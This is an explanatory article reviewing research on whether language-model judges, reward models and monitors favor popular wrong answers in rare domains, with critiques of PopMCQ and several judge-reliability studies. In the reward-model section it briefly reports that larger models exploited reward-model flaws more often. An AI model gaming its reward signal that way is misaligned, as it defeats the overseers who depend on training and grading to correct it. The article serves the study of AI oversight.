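# Do AI overseers favor popular answers when judging work in rare domains?

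## AI overseers, rare domains and popular wrong answers

An AI overseer is any AI system that checks the output of another. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers now give much of the checking to language models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) lists four such uses: grading benchmarks, filtering other models' training text, supplying the reward signal in training, and monitoring models after release. Scalable oversight, the search for methods that let a weaker supervisor judge a stronger system correctly, also often relies on AI overseers. One proposal is debate between two models.

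An AI overseer helps only if it tends to be right where the model it oversees is wrong. That is hardest to confirm in a rare domain, a subject that training data covers thinly and that few people can check. The worry is that the overseer might prefer popular wrong answers to correct answers that are rare. A popular wrong answer is one that most people or most models would give, or one that names something much better known than the truth. The overseer might instead just be ignorant of rare subjects, as most people are, and make mistakes in every direction. Such scattered mistakes partly cancel out over many answers, but a consistent preference doesn't cancel out, and a model in training can learn it.

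### Judges, reward models and monitors

A judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, write the input for a comparison as $(I, Q, R_1, R_2)$, which stands for an instruction, a question and two responses. Some judges also get a reference answer, a trusted correct answer to grade against. In a typical case, described in NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company generated worked solutions to about 95,000 mathematics problems, had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compare each solution with a reference answer, and kept the 545,431 solutions that the judge marked correct as training data. A judge without a reference answer has to determine what is correct itself instead of mostly comparing, which leaves more room for an answer's popularity to influence the judgment.

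A reward model outputs a score that developers then train another model to raise. The classic design is a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. Newer ones write text first. The reward model for Nemotron 3 Ultra reads a conversation and two candidate responses, then predicts a score for each and a ranking, but training uses only the overall scores. A flaw in a reward model does more damage than a flaw in a benchmark grader because training rewards the model for exploiting it. NVIDIA's engineers saw larger and more capable models exploit these flaws more often. The distinction between judges and reward models has also become less clear. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes dropping single-number reward models altogether. The model in training also does the grading, and its grading improves along with its other skills.

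A monitor is an automated system that checks a model's output or internal activity and flags problems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring for misaligned behavior whenever outside users let the model operate tools. Inside the company, monitors check the full record of each run, including the model's written reasoning, and give each flag a severity. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many higher-severity flags as its predecessor. These monitors mostly check conduct, so a popular wrong answer matters only when judging whether an action is harmful depends on a specialized fact.

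### Four meanings of "popular"

Studies of AI overseers use "popular" in at least four ways, which are easy to confuse. For example, nearly every language model will name Canberra as the capital of Australia, although Sydney is far more famous. Canberra is the popular answer if "popular" means given by most models, but Sydney is if it means famous.

Researchers usually measure how famous a subject or name is by counting visits to its Wikipedia page. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared page views with signals of familiarity inside 22 models and found an average rank correlation of 0.70, which is strong, though the two measures can still differ considerably.

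A "popular" answer can mean the one most people or most models give. Measuring this requires surveying people or sampling answers from many models. An obscure name can be popular in this sense if it is the standard answer to its question.

The usual measure of familiar wording is perplexity, or how unexpected a text is to a model. Low perplexity means the text is familiar. Perplexity is a property of the sentence, so it can change while the claim stays the same. A writer can put a little-known truth in stock phrases, or a common error in unusual ones.

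In one kind of test, the experimenter states a majority opinion in the prompt, such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better", and checks whether the verdict changes. Ye and colleagues call the resulting error bandwagon bias.

Testing whether AI judges follow a claimed majority does not show whether they favor famous names. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports a bandwagon test, which adds a line about an invented majority to the prompt. The test found no bias in any of five language-model judges from 2026, but did find it in five of eight typed decision models, a cheaper class of judge that returns probabilities instead of text. The added line had the same form for every question and was unrelated to what people believe about the subject, so a judge could ignore it completely and still favor the famous name. Evidence that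 a model picks famous names likewise doesn't show that it would be swayed by what a prompt claims about public opinion.

### Conflict cases and the popularity tilt

Most popular answers are correct, which makes the problem hard to see. A conflict case is a question on which the popular answer is wrong and a less popular one is right. Any other question is an ordinary case.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and the popular answer is right in 80 pairs and wrong in 20. A judge that always picks the popular answer, without reading the question, scores 80%. A judge that reads carefully but errs on a random fifth of the pairs gets the same score, so average accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. On the 20 pairs where the popular answer is wrong, the first judge scores 0% and the second scores about 80%.

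The reason is arithmetic. Write $e_o$ for a judge's error rate on ordinary cases and $e_c$ for its error rate on conflict cases. The overall error is

$$0.8\,e_o + 0.2\,e_c,$$

and a score of 80% only says that this sum equals 0.2. Many pairs of values fit, including a judge that misses 10% of ordinary cases and 60% of conflict cases.

| Judge | Ordinary cases right (of 80) | Conflict cases right (of 20) | Total right (of 100) |
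|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the popular answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Errs at random on a fifth of pairs | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Misses 10% of ordinary, 60% of conflict cases | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Knows 60% of pairs, picks the popular answer on the rest | 80 | 12 | 92 |

The popularity tilt is a judge's extra error on conflict cases, beyond what its general ignorance of the subject explains. If the ordinary cases are as hard as the conflict cases, a simple measure is

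$$\text{tilt} = e_c - e_o,$$

because ignorance without a preference raises both terms equally and drops out. The always-popular judge has a tilt of 100 percentage points and the random-error judge has none.

The judge in the last row of the table knows the answer to 60% of the pairs of each kind and picks the popular answer for the rest. It scores 92% overall, while a judge that flipped a coin when it did not know would score 80%. Anyone choosing a judge by average accuracy on this benchmark would therefore choose the one that falls back on popular answers. But in the conflict cases, where the rare answer is right, that judge scores only 60% and the coin-flipper scores 80%. So a tilt toward popular answers can come from a sensible habit rather than a badly made judge.

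Many overseers see one answer at a time and accept or reject it. They can fail in two ways, with separate rates:

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

$$\text{false rejection rate} = \frac{\text{correct answers rejected}}{\text{all correct answers}}$$

On conflict cases, where the popular answer is wrong and the correct one is rare, a judge that favors popular answers would have higher rates of both false acceptance and false rejection. False acceptance alone could instead reflect leniency, since a judge that says "yes" to everything accepts every popular wrong answer. In the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, the models' text verdicts leaned systematically toward "yes". Evaluators can rule out leniency by giving the judge obscure wrong answers too, since a lenient judge would also accept those.

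An overseer's approvals can be much less trustworthy in a rare domain just because more of the answers it judges are wrong, even if it doesn't favor popular answers. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, it accepts 840, and 30 of those (about 4%) are wrong. In a harder field where only 500 of the 1,000 are correct, the same judge accepts 600, and 150 of those (25%) are wrong.

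### Why long-tail ignorance is not yet a tilt

The oldest evidence about rare domains concerns recall. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The team then trained a smaller model from scratch without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, so the link between document count and accuracy is probably causal.

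*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) found the same pattern with Wikipedia page views. Three models of very different sizes scored between 15% and 19% on the 4,000 least popular of its 14,000 questions.

Those models are long out of date, and newer ones usually store obscure facts but have trouble recalling them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could reproduce it when given the passage leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, though, they could not reliably recall 25–33% of them, and the gap in recall between popular and obscure facts often exceeded 25%. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled.

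These curves don't establish that models favor popular answers, because they show how often models are wrong but not which wrong answers they prefer. A judge with no knowledge and no preference would get half of the ordinary pairs and half of the conflict cases right. Mallen and colleagues measured the popularity of the subject in the question, and Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that link the subject to the right answer. Neither study measured the popularity of the competing wrong answer. The two candidate answers to a question about an obscure village may be equally obscure, in which case a preference for popular answers would not affect the judge's choice.

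Mallen and colleagues remark that when a type of question has few possible answers, models often give the most dominant one, such as "red" for a color. That looks like the fallback habit in the last row of the table. But these models were answering questions, and a judge has an easier task because the text it is given may include the right answer. Calderon and colleagues found that turning a fact around (asking which band first played at a certain club, instead of where the band first played) made it harder for models to produce the answer but no harder to pick it from a list. Recall scores therefore probably overstate how much a judge doesn't know.

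### What a convincing test needs

Testing whether a judge favors popular answers requires knowing the truth by some means other than popularity, which is hard in obscure subjects. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected little-seen web documents that contradict each other and kept only questions for which independent, authoritative sources supported each account. Of 8,254 candidate questions, 1,094 remained after validation and the removal of duplicates. One asks for Mother Teresa's birth date, which sources give as either August 26 or August 27, 1910. A test builder who treated the more common account as the truth would mark a judge wrong for accepting the other, and the benchmark would have the bias it was meant to detect. Asking a model to write the answer key would not solve this, since the best of the 32 models they tested gave both accounts on only 52.4%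 of the questions.

Conflict cases need to be compared with ordinary cases of equal difficulty, because a high error rate on conflict cases may otherwise only mean that those questions were harder. The cleanest way to match them is to keep the question and the right answer fixed and change only the wrong answer, from a famous one to an equally plausible obscure one. Abdallah and colleagues do much the same for models that answer questions in their benchmark PopMCQ. The test also needs enough cases. With 20 conflict cases, a judge whose true accuracy is 80% will get 13 to 19 right in about 96% of runs, so a moderate bias toward popular answers would be hard to distinguish from chance.

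Last, the test has to check whether the judge has the relevant knowledge. The usual method is to ask it the question beforehand without showing any candidate answers. If it answers correctly and later prefers the popular wrong answer, lack of knowledge is a poor explanation. A failure to answer is weaker evidence, because models encode many facts they cannot recall on demand. A fairer check would let the judge reason first, or would test whether it can pick the right answer over an obscure wrong one. If it can do the latter but fails when the wrong answer is popular, it has the knowledge and is not using it.

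## Do models pick the more famous option?

In the benchmark PopMCQ, Abdallah and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions and varied how famous the wrong options were. The models answered the questions themselves, and the next section covers models that grade others' answers. Answering multiple-choice questions still resembles judging, since a judge comparing two responses also has to pick the right one from a short list.

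The team concludes that models systematically prefer popular wrong options to less popular right ones. Most of the figures supporting this result from how the team chose the wrong options. A better comparison, using the same data, shows almost no effect in small open models. It shows an effect in commercial models, but their results contain an inconsistency.

### Six versions of each question

The 12,210 questions come from four existing sets. EntityQuestions supplies 9,584 simple questions about named people, places and things. Another 1,050 come from Natural Questions, 702 from WebQuestions, and 874 from MuSiQue, whose questions require linking several facts. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers, ranging from famous to obscure. An option's popularity score is based on its Wikipedia page views between 2015 and 2024, scaled so that the most viewed option in each question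 scores 1. In one MuSiQue question, the right answer is Marie de' Medici, who scores 0.356, but the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois, who scores 1.

Each question then appears in six versions, S1 to S6. The table gives the average accuracy of 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters across the four question sets. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Version | Wrong options | Average accuracy (%) |
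|---|---|---|
| S1, baseline | Three at random | 42.5 |
| S2, popular trap | The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | 43.8 |
| S3, gradient | One high, one medium and one lower in popularity, all above the right answer | 42.4 |
| S4, direct contest | The most popular one and two of medium popularity | 40.1 |
| S5, reverse control | Three less popular than the right answer | 43.3 |
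| S6, none of the above | The most popular one and two of the least popular; "None of the above" is correct | 14.5 |

Every S2 question is a conflict case, which reverses the usual relation between fame and truth. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) took three sets of factual exam questions, in biopsychology, immunopharmacology and general science. They fetched the Wikipedia passages closest to each question's options and counted how many passages matched each option best. Always choosing the option with the most passages, without reading the question, scored up to 9.0% above chance, so a preference for the better-known option helps a little in ordinary exams.

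### Headline results that follow from the design

The paper reports a correlation of −0.89 under S2 between correctness and the popularity of the chosen option. Models chose popular but wrong options 66% of the time. When they erred under S2 on questions they had already answered correctly without seeing any options, they chose an option more popular than the correct answer 99.8% of the time.

The last figure was all but guaranteed, because every wrong option under S2 is more popular than the right one, so any error, whatever its cause, goes to a more popular option. The correlation also has to be negative, because right choices are always the least popular option in their question.

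The −0.89 and the 66% also describe a single model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on MuSiQue. Falcon-7B, an older model, got 26.1% of the same questions right, about what guessing would give. Its correlation was −0.87 and its rate of popular choices was 70.7%, so a model that barely beats guessing looks as biased as DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

DeepSeek-V2-Lite got 31.1% of these questions right and 68.9% wrong, so its 66% "high-popularity selection rate" is nearly its whole error rate. The paper's appendix defines this measure as the share of choices that fall on the two most popular of the four options, so a guesser should score 50%. By that definition, Falcon's 70.7% would mean that it chose the third most popular option about 3% of the time and the least popular one 26% of the time, which is hard to believe. More likely, the famous options often tied for the top score, in which case the rate counts almost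 every wrong answer.

Some of the paper's secondary findings have the same weakness. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy under S2 rose from 37.4% to 57.8% as the models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, while the correlation only moved from −0.895 to −0.845. Abdallah and colleagues infer that the bias persists at scale, but under S2 the correlation would stay strongly negative for any model that still makes a fair number of mistakes. They also report that accuracy was only about 3% when a model chose a very popular option, which again follows largely from the design. A little more interesting is the models' confidence in those choices, which was about 52%, much the same as for obscure ones.

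### The same question with famous and obscure wrong options

The question and the right answer are the same under S2 and S5, so any drop in accuracy from S5 to S2 measures how much the model favors the more popular answer.

For the small models there is hardly any drop. Llama-3-8B scored 44.9% on MuSiQue with random wrong options, 45.5% with famous ones and 44.9% under the reverse control. The larger open models look similar. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 52.6% under S2 and 52.4% under S5, and the largest Qwen2.5 model scored 47.4% and 49.0%. Averaging the per-model results over all 22 models gives:

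| Question set | S2, famous wrong options (%) | S5, reverse control (%) | Drop under S2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 51.0 | 44.6 | −6.4 |
| Natural Questions | 44.7 | 44.7 | 0.0 |
| MuSiQue | 36.9 | 36.5 | −0.4 |
| WebQuestions | 42.6 | 47.2 | 4.6 |

Only the results on WebQuestions, the smallest set, point in the direction the paper claims. On EntityQuestions, which has more than three quarters of the questions, models answered correctly noticeably more often when the wrong option was famous.

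This doesn't prove that the models have no tilt, because the comparison has two flaws that could hide one. The first is that S5 is not a clean control, because the team used the S1 version instead when the pool held too few options less popular than the right answer. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but it must have been fairly often, because on MuSiQue the option that models chose under S5 was on average slightly more popular than the right answer, by 0.026. That would be impossible if the right answer were always the most popular option. The substitution makes S5 more like S1 and so shrinks any real difference between S5 and S2.

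The other flaw is that fame isn't the only thing that changes between versions. Accuracy sometimes rises from S1 to S2, and Abdallah and colleagues suggest that this is because globally famous names may fit the question badly and be easy to rule out. That seems reasonable, and the poor fit could cancel out a real pull toward famous names. But it also undermines their claim that the six versions differ only in popularity. They defend the claim by noting that GPT-4o's plausibility ratings for the wrong answers correlate only weakly with popularity, at 0.19 to 0.23. A weak correlation across all the wrong answers doesn't establish that the three most famous ones are as tempting as three random ones. A better test would use the existing ratings to choose famous and obscure wrong answers rated equally plausible.

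Results on two other versions hint at a modest preference for famous names. S4 sets one very famous name beside two moderately known ones. Its average accuracy was 3.2 points below S5's and the lowest of the five versions in which a real name is the right answer. In S6, where none of the names is right, models chose the most famous name 34% of the time and "None of the above" 11% of the time, leaving 55% for the two obscure names, or about 27% each. The famous name therefore led each obscure one by roughly 7 points, though part of that gap may be because it was more plausible.

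### The commercial models

The team also ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, on the 874 MuSiQue questions. Here accuracy does fall when the wrong options are famous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% with random wrong options, 58.7% with famous ones and 67.3% under the reverse control. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6% in the same conditions. Taken at face value, the tilt toward famous options, measured as the gap between the last two scores, is 8.6 points for Claude and 9.2 for Gemini, more than chance would easily produce with this many questions.

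However, the numbers in these same rows can't all be right. Under S2 the right answer is the least popular of the four options, so a correct choice is never one of the two most popular. Accuracy and the high-popularity selection rate therefore can't add up to more than 100%, but they add up to 109.2% for Claude (58.7 plus 50.5), 107.5% for Gemini and 109.3% for o1-mini. The sums for the open models are all below 100%.

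The correlations look odd too. Under S2, Claude's is −0.61 and Phi-4's is −0.86, although the two models have fairly similar accuracy on the same questions. Both oddities could arise if the right answer was not always the least popular option in the commercial models' questions, or if the team computed popularity differently for those models.

The drops in accuracy may well be real, because measuring accuracy requires only an answer key, not popularity scores. They are still the paper's best evidence that models favor popular options. But this assumes that the commercial models received the S2 questions as described, and the other columns cast doubt on that. The correlations and selection rates for these models are best ignored until someone reruns the test, which would be easy because the questions are public.

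The paper also concludes that reasoning weakens the bias. o1-mini's accuracy fell 5.6 points between S1 and S2, compared with 6.4 for Claude and 7.4 for Gemini, but differences that small could easily be noise. The paper's only other evidence for this conclusion is the doubtful correlations. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

### Did the models know the right answer?

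To check whether the models knew the answers, the team asked five open models the MuSiQue questions without any options. The team then tested each model on the S2 versions of the questions it had answered correctly. Across 1,529 such cases, the models got only 52.0% right.

That is a surprisingly poor score, but it doesn't show that fame was the cause. The team doesn't report accuracy on the same questions under S1 or S5. If the models also missed about half of them when the wrong options were obscure, the problem would be the multiple-choice format.

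Gemma-2-9B's results suggest that the multiple-choice format causes errors. The model answered 26.2% of the questions correctly without options. If it had known those answers and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 45% on the multiple-choice versions, but it scored between 29% and 34% whether the wrong options were random, famous or mostly obscure. Under S2, it also did no better on the questions it had answered correctly without options (33.5%) than on all of them (33.6%).

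The 99.8% figure comes from this test, where some of the reported shares seem slightly inconsistent with the error counts. Three of the five models have shares below 100%, at 99.5%, 99.6% and 99.8%. Each of them made between 131 and 138 errors, so a single exception would lower the share to about 99.3%. The reported values don't correspond to any whole number of errors, unless they average several runs that the paper doesn't mention.

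As a second argument that the models knew the right answers, Abdallah and colleagues report that about 29% of all S2 errors were on questions the same model got right under S5. They say this directly confirms that lack of knowledge can't explain many of the failures. But a model that guessed blindly among four options would still get 25% of its missed S2 questions right under S5.

*TINY*, a 2025 paper, describes models choosing an option because of its position in the list or the letter beside it rather than its content. PopMCQ puts the options in random order, so some answers will change between versions regardless of which wrong options are used.

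Changes of this kind go both ways, so the question is whether more answers went from right to wrong when the famous options came in than went from wrong to right. The paper reports only one direction: in 14.8% of trials, a model was wrong under S2 and right under S5. The other direction follows from its tables. Weighting every question equally, models were right in 44.2% of trials under S5 and 49.0% under S2. The share that was right under both is

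$$44.2 - 14.8 = 29.4\%,$$

which leaves

$$49.0 - 29.4 = 19.6\%$$

right with famous wrong options and wrong under the reverse control. The unreported flips outnumber the reported ones. WebQuestions is again the exception, with 17.4% of trials in the reported direction and about 12.8% in the other. There, some of the errors probably do come from famous names, or from something that accompanies them.

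### PopDebias

The paper also proposes a correction, PopDebias, which lowers a model's probability for each option according to the option's popularity. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for option $i$ and $\text{Pop}_i$ is its popularity, the corrected probability is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i w_i}{\sum_j p_j w_j}, \qquad w_i = 1 - b\,\frac{\text{Pop}_i}{\max_j \text{Pop}_j}.$$

The number $b$ sets how strongly to penalize popularity. PopDebias estimates it for each question from the spread of the options' popularity, the highest popularity among them, the popularity and rank of the model's choice, and the model's confidence. To learn this estimate, it needs questions with known answers, by default 10% of the data. It learns from them to predict how much more popular the model's choice is than the right answer.

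In one worked example from the paper, the model prefers the most popular option, A, but the right answer is C. A simpler backup formula gives $b = 0.732$.

| Option | Popularity | Model's probability | Weight | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.268 | 0.221 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.523 | 0.270 |
| C (right) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.722 | 0.298 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.682 | 0.211 |

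For A, 0.40 × 0.268 = 0.107, and for C, 0.20 × 0.722 = 0.144. Dividing each option's product by the total for all four, 0.484, gives the last column, where C now ranks first. A final step moves all four probabilities toward 25% to reduce overconfidence. This lowers C to 0.284 but doesn't change the order.

The calculation doesn't use any information about which option is right. If A had been right and the other numbers had stayed the same, PopDebias would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Average accuracy rose by 31.9 points under S2 and by 2.5 under S5, even though a correction strong enough to help that much under S2 would be expected to lower accuracy under S5. Abdallah and colleagues take this as evidence that the method adapts to each question and corrects only when the more famous option is wrong.

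A less favorable explanation is that the team fitted $b$ separately for each version, rather than once on a mixture. The paper doesn't state which it did. With separate fits, the model's choice would never be less popular than the truth in the calibration questions for S2, so $b$ would be large. In those for a clean S5, the choice would never be more popular, so $b$ would be zero. The method would then be using information about whether fame misleads, which a real user wouldn't have in advance.

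Falcon-7B's result supports this worry. PopDebias raised its accuracy on the MuSiQue questions under S2 from 26.1% to 77.0%. The model barely beat guessing before the correction, so it had little knowledge to recover, and nearly all of the gain must come from the popularity scores. Under S2 those scores reveal the right answer, since always choosing the least popular option scores 100%. Under S1, where the wrong options are random, the average gain was only about 7 points, and some of that may be because most of the right answers in PopMCQ are obscure.

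Simpler remedies had little effect. Warning the models that popular options might be wrong changed accuracy under S2 by between −4.2 points (Qwen2.5-7B) and +2.8 points (Llama-3-8B), and ten solved examples raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 2 points. Abdallah and colleagues conclude that prompting can't fix the bias, but one would also expect these small changes if fame caused few of the errors.

A fair test of PopDebias would fit $b$ once, on questions where the famous option is sometimes right, and use that value for every version. In the exams that Zotos and colleagues studied, the better-known option is right slightly more often than chance. On exams like these, a correction fitted only on S2 would probably lower scores.

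## Judges that grade against their own answer

A judge without a reference answer can work out its own answer to the question and mark each candidate answer by whether it matches. The judge may include its own answer in its written reasoning or leave it unstated.

Grading against the judge's own answer works well when that answer is right. When it is popular but wrong, the judge accepts the same mistake from any model and rejects the correct answer. Any bias toward famous names in a model's own answers, the kind PopMCQ tried to measure, would therefore also affect its grading.

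### What a hidden key predicts

Suppose a judge grades purely by matching. Let $s$ be the share of questions it answers correctly. Let $m$ be the chance that, when it is wrong, its mistake is the same as the one it is grading. Then

$$\text{false rejection rate} = 1 - s, \qquad \text{false acceptance rate} = (1 - s)\,m.$$

A judge that answers 60% of questions correctly rejects 40% of correct answers. The share of wrong answers it accepts depends on $m$. If wrong answers vary widely, $m$ might be 0.05, and the judge accepts only 2% of wrong answers. If most models make the same mistake, $m$ might be 0.7, and it accepts 28%. A matching judge therefore rejects correct answers when it simply doesn't know them, but it accepts many wrong answers only if it makes the same mistakes.

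A judge that grades by matching answers to its own can do worse than guessing. If it always gets a three-option question wrong, it rejects every correct answer and accepts a wrong one half the time, when that answer matches its own. Its accuracy is 0% on correct answers and 50% on wrong ones, an average of 25%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation for judges that scored below chance on hard reasoning problems with few options. It adds that more options weaken the effect, which is true if the wrong answers are spread across them. If every wrong answer matches the judge's, the judge scores 0% however many options there are.

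### Do judges really work this way?

Zhou and colleagues used 15 models as both solvers and judges on 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges had no reference answers. The team measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it, so the correct answer to a hard problem is also rare among models.

As problems got harder, judges in all three areas accepted a smaller share of the correct answers, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no consistent trend. If judges favor popular answers, one would expect them both to reject correct answers that are rare and to accept more wrong ones, and the study found only the first effect. The formulas above allow for this if the wrong answers to hard problems are scattered, but the study didn't measure whether they were.

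Zhou and colleagues also checked directly whether GPT-4o was grading against its own answer. They sampled 5,000 correct solutions at each difficulty level and had a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, read GPT-4o's reasoning about them. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections included a solution of its own that contained a mistake. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any argument for rejecting a correct answer has to contain a false claim, and the test also counted partial and implicit solutions. It does show that GPT-4o often solves problems while judging them, without being asked to. The other 60.9% of false rejections either had another cause or relied on an answer that GPT-4o didn't write down.

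Only some of the scores fit pure matching. On mathematics problems that 20–30% of attempts solved, Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% and had an average accuracy as a judge of about 0.7. Matching predicts this accuracy if $m$ is close to zero, since $(0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7$. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the same problems, which predicts an accuracy of 0.8, but it also scored about 0.7. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, so matching predicts that both would be nearly perfect judges, but their scores differed by about 0.1.

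Another result is even harder to explain by matching. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. A matching judge accepts a wrong answer only when it reached the same one itself, so Qwen2.5-72B would have had to share Qwen3-32B's wrong answer on 83% of those problems. More likely, well-constructed solutions misled it. Zhou and colleagues found that strong models contradict themselves less and make fewer basic arithmetic errors, so a judge has fewer such errors to catch.

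*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, is often cited as evidence that how well a model judges answers depends on how well it can answer the questions itself. It contains 350 pairs of responses to difficult questions, with one right and one wrong response in each pair. GPT-4o answered 54.6% of the questions correctly and picked the right response in 56.6% of the pairs. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 64.6% and 64.3%. However, the prompt told the judges to write their own answer before comparing the responses, so the prompt itself produces some of the similarity between the two scores.

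JudgeBench reports some exceptions. All four models tested in both roles were better at judging mathematics than solving it, GPT-4o by 16 points, but worse at judging code than writing it. A judge can sometimes spot a faulty step in a calculation without knowing the final answer, but it is harder to see how it could catch an error in an isolated fact, such as the birthplace of a minor composer.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

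If judges lean on their own answers, they should grade worse on questions they can't answer, and giving them a correct reference answer should fix this. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested both predictions. The team collected 1,200 responses from six models to 160 new business and finance questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a popular chatbot test. Three analysts with finance degrees labeled each response. The team dropped the 13% of cases without a clear verdict, then used the rest to test five judges.

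MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One gives the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3. A judge using that answer key would have marked correct answers wrong.

Each judge graded with no reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with one written by a human expert. The team measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa,

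$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Chance agreement gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. The table shows the results when judges chose between a right and a wrong response.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
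|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Giving a judge its own answer as the reference makes explicit the answer key it otherwise uses implicitly. This raised agreement for all five judges on questions they could answer and lowered it on questions they couldn't. Each drop is small compared with its margin of error (GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.28 ± 0.15 to 0.14 ± 0.17), but all five judges showed one. The pattern was weaker when the judges graded one response at a time. Using their own answer as the reference then slightly raised agreement for four of the five judges even on questions they had got wrong, which we wouldn't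 expect if they were only matching responses to the reference.

Questions a judge can't answer are also harder in general, which could lower its agreement with the analysts for other reasons. But when GPT-4o was given human references, its agreement on the questions it couldn't answer rose from 0.28 to 0.80, close to the 0.86 it reached on the others, so most of the problem was the missing answer. Some of the improvement may be because the analysts could see the same human-written solutions when they labeled the responses.

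Krumdick and colleagues also report that a weak judge with a human reference agrees better with the analysts than a strong judge with a machine-written one. That holds when judges grade single responses, where Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with human references and GPT-4o scored 0.52 with its own. When judges choose between two responses, GPT-4o does better, scoring 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

The effect of a reference answer depends on whether it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its answers worked about as well as human references (agreement was 0.61 and 0.69, not a significant difference). Agreement was 0.46 without a reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. It fell to 0.21 with a human-written solution edited to be subtly wrong, mostly because judges rejected correct responses. This is the paper's best evidence that a plausible wrong reference makes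 judging worse, since the experimenters chose the reference and kept the questions the same.

Like the recall studies, this doesn't yet show a preference for popular answers, because the team didn't record whether the judges' mistakes were common ones.

### Checking one's own family

A judge is most likely to share a mistake with the answer it is grading when it wrote that answer itself, and probably next most likely when a closely related model wrote it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared judges checking their own answers, answers from models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. The study covers nine benchmarks and 37 models, 21 of which are in the main analysis.

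The team wanted to know how much a judge improves a solver that keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer. Their measure is

$$\text{verifier gain} = \text{precision} - \text{solver accuracy},$$

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The judge in the first section's example, which accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, adds 25 points to a solver that is right half the time but only about 6 to one that is right 90% of the time.

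The gain is positive exactly when the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. A judge that approves every answer it would have given itself, right or wrong, has a gain of zero on its own answers. A judge that shares a popular mistake with another solver can have a negative gain, because it rejects the solver's occasional correct answers.

The measure overstates how much a judge can help when the solver keeps repeating the same wrong answer. Suppose a solver always gets half the questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others. A perfect judge would have a precision of 100% and a gain of 50 points, but trying again would never produce a correct answer to the second half. Lu and colleagues explicitly assume that the solver sometimes gets each question right, which rules this case out. That assumption may well fail when a wrong answer is popular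 in a rare domain.

In the experiments, more accurate models were more accurate judges overall. But they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Checking improved results least when models checked themselves and usually most when they checked models from other families. Lu and colleagues conclude that models are biased toward solutions that resemble their own.

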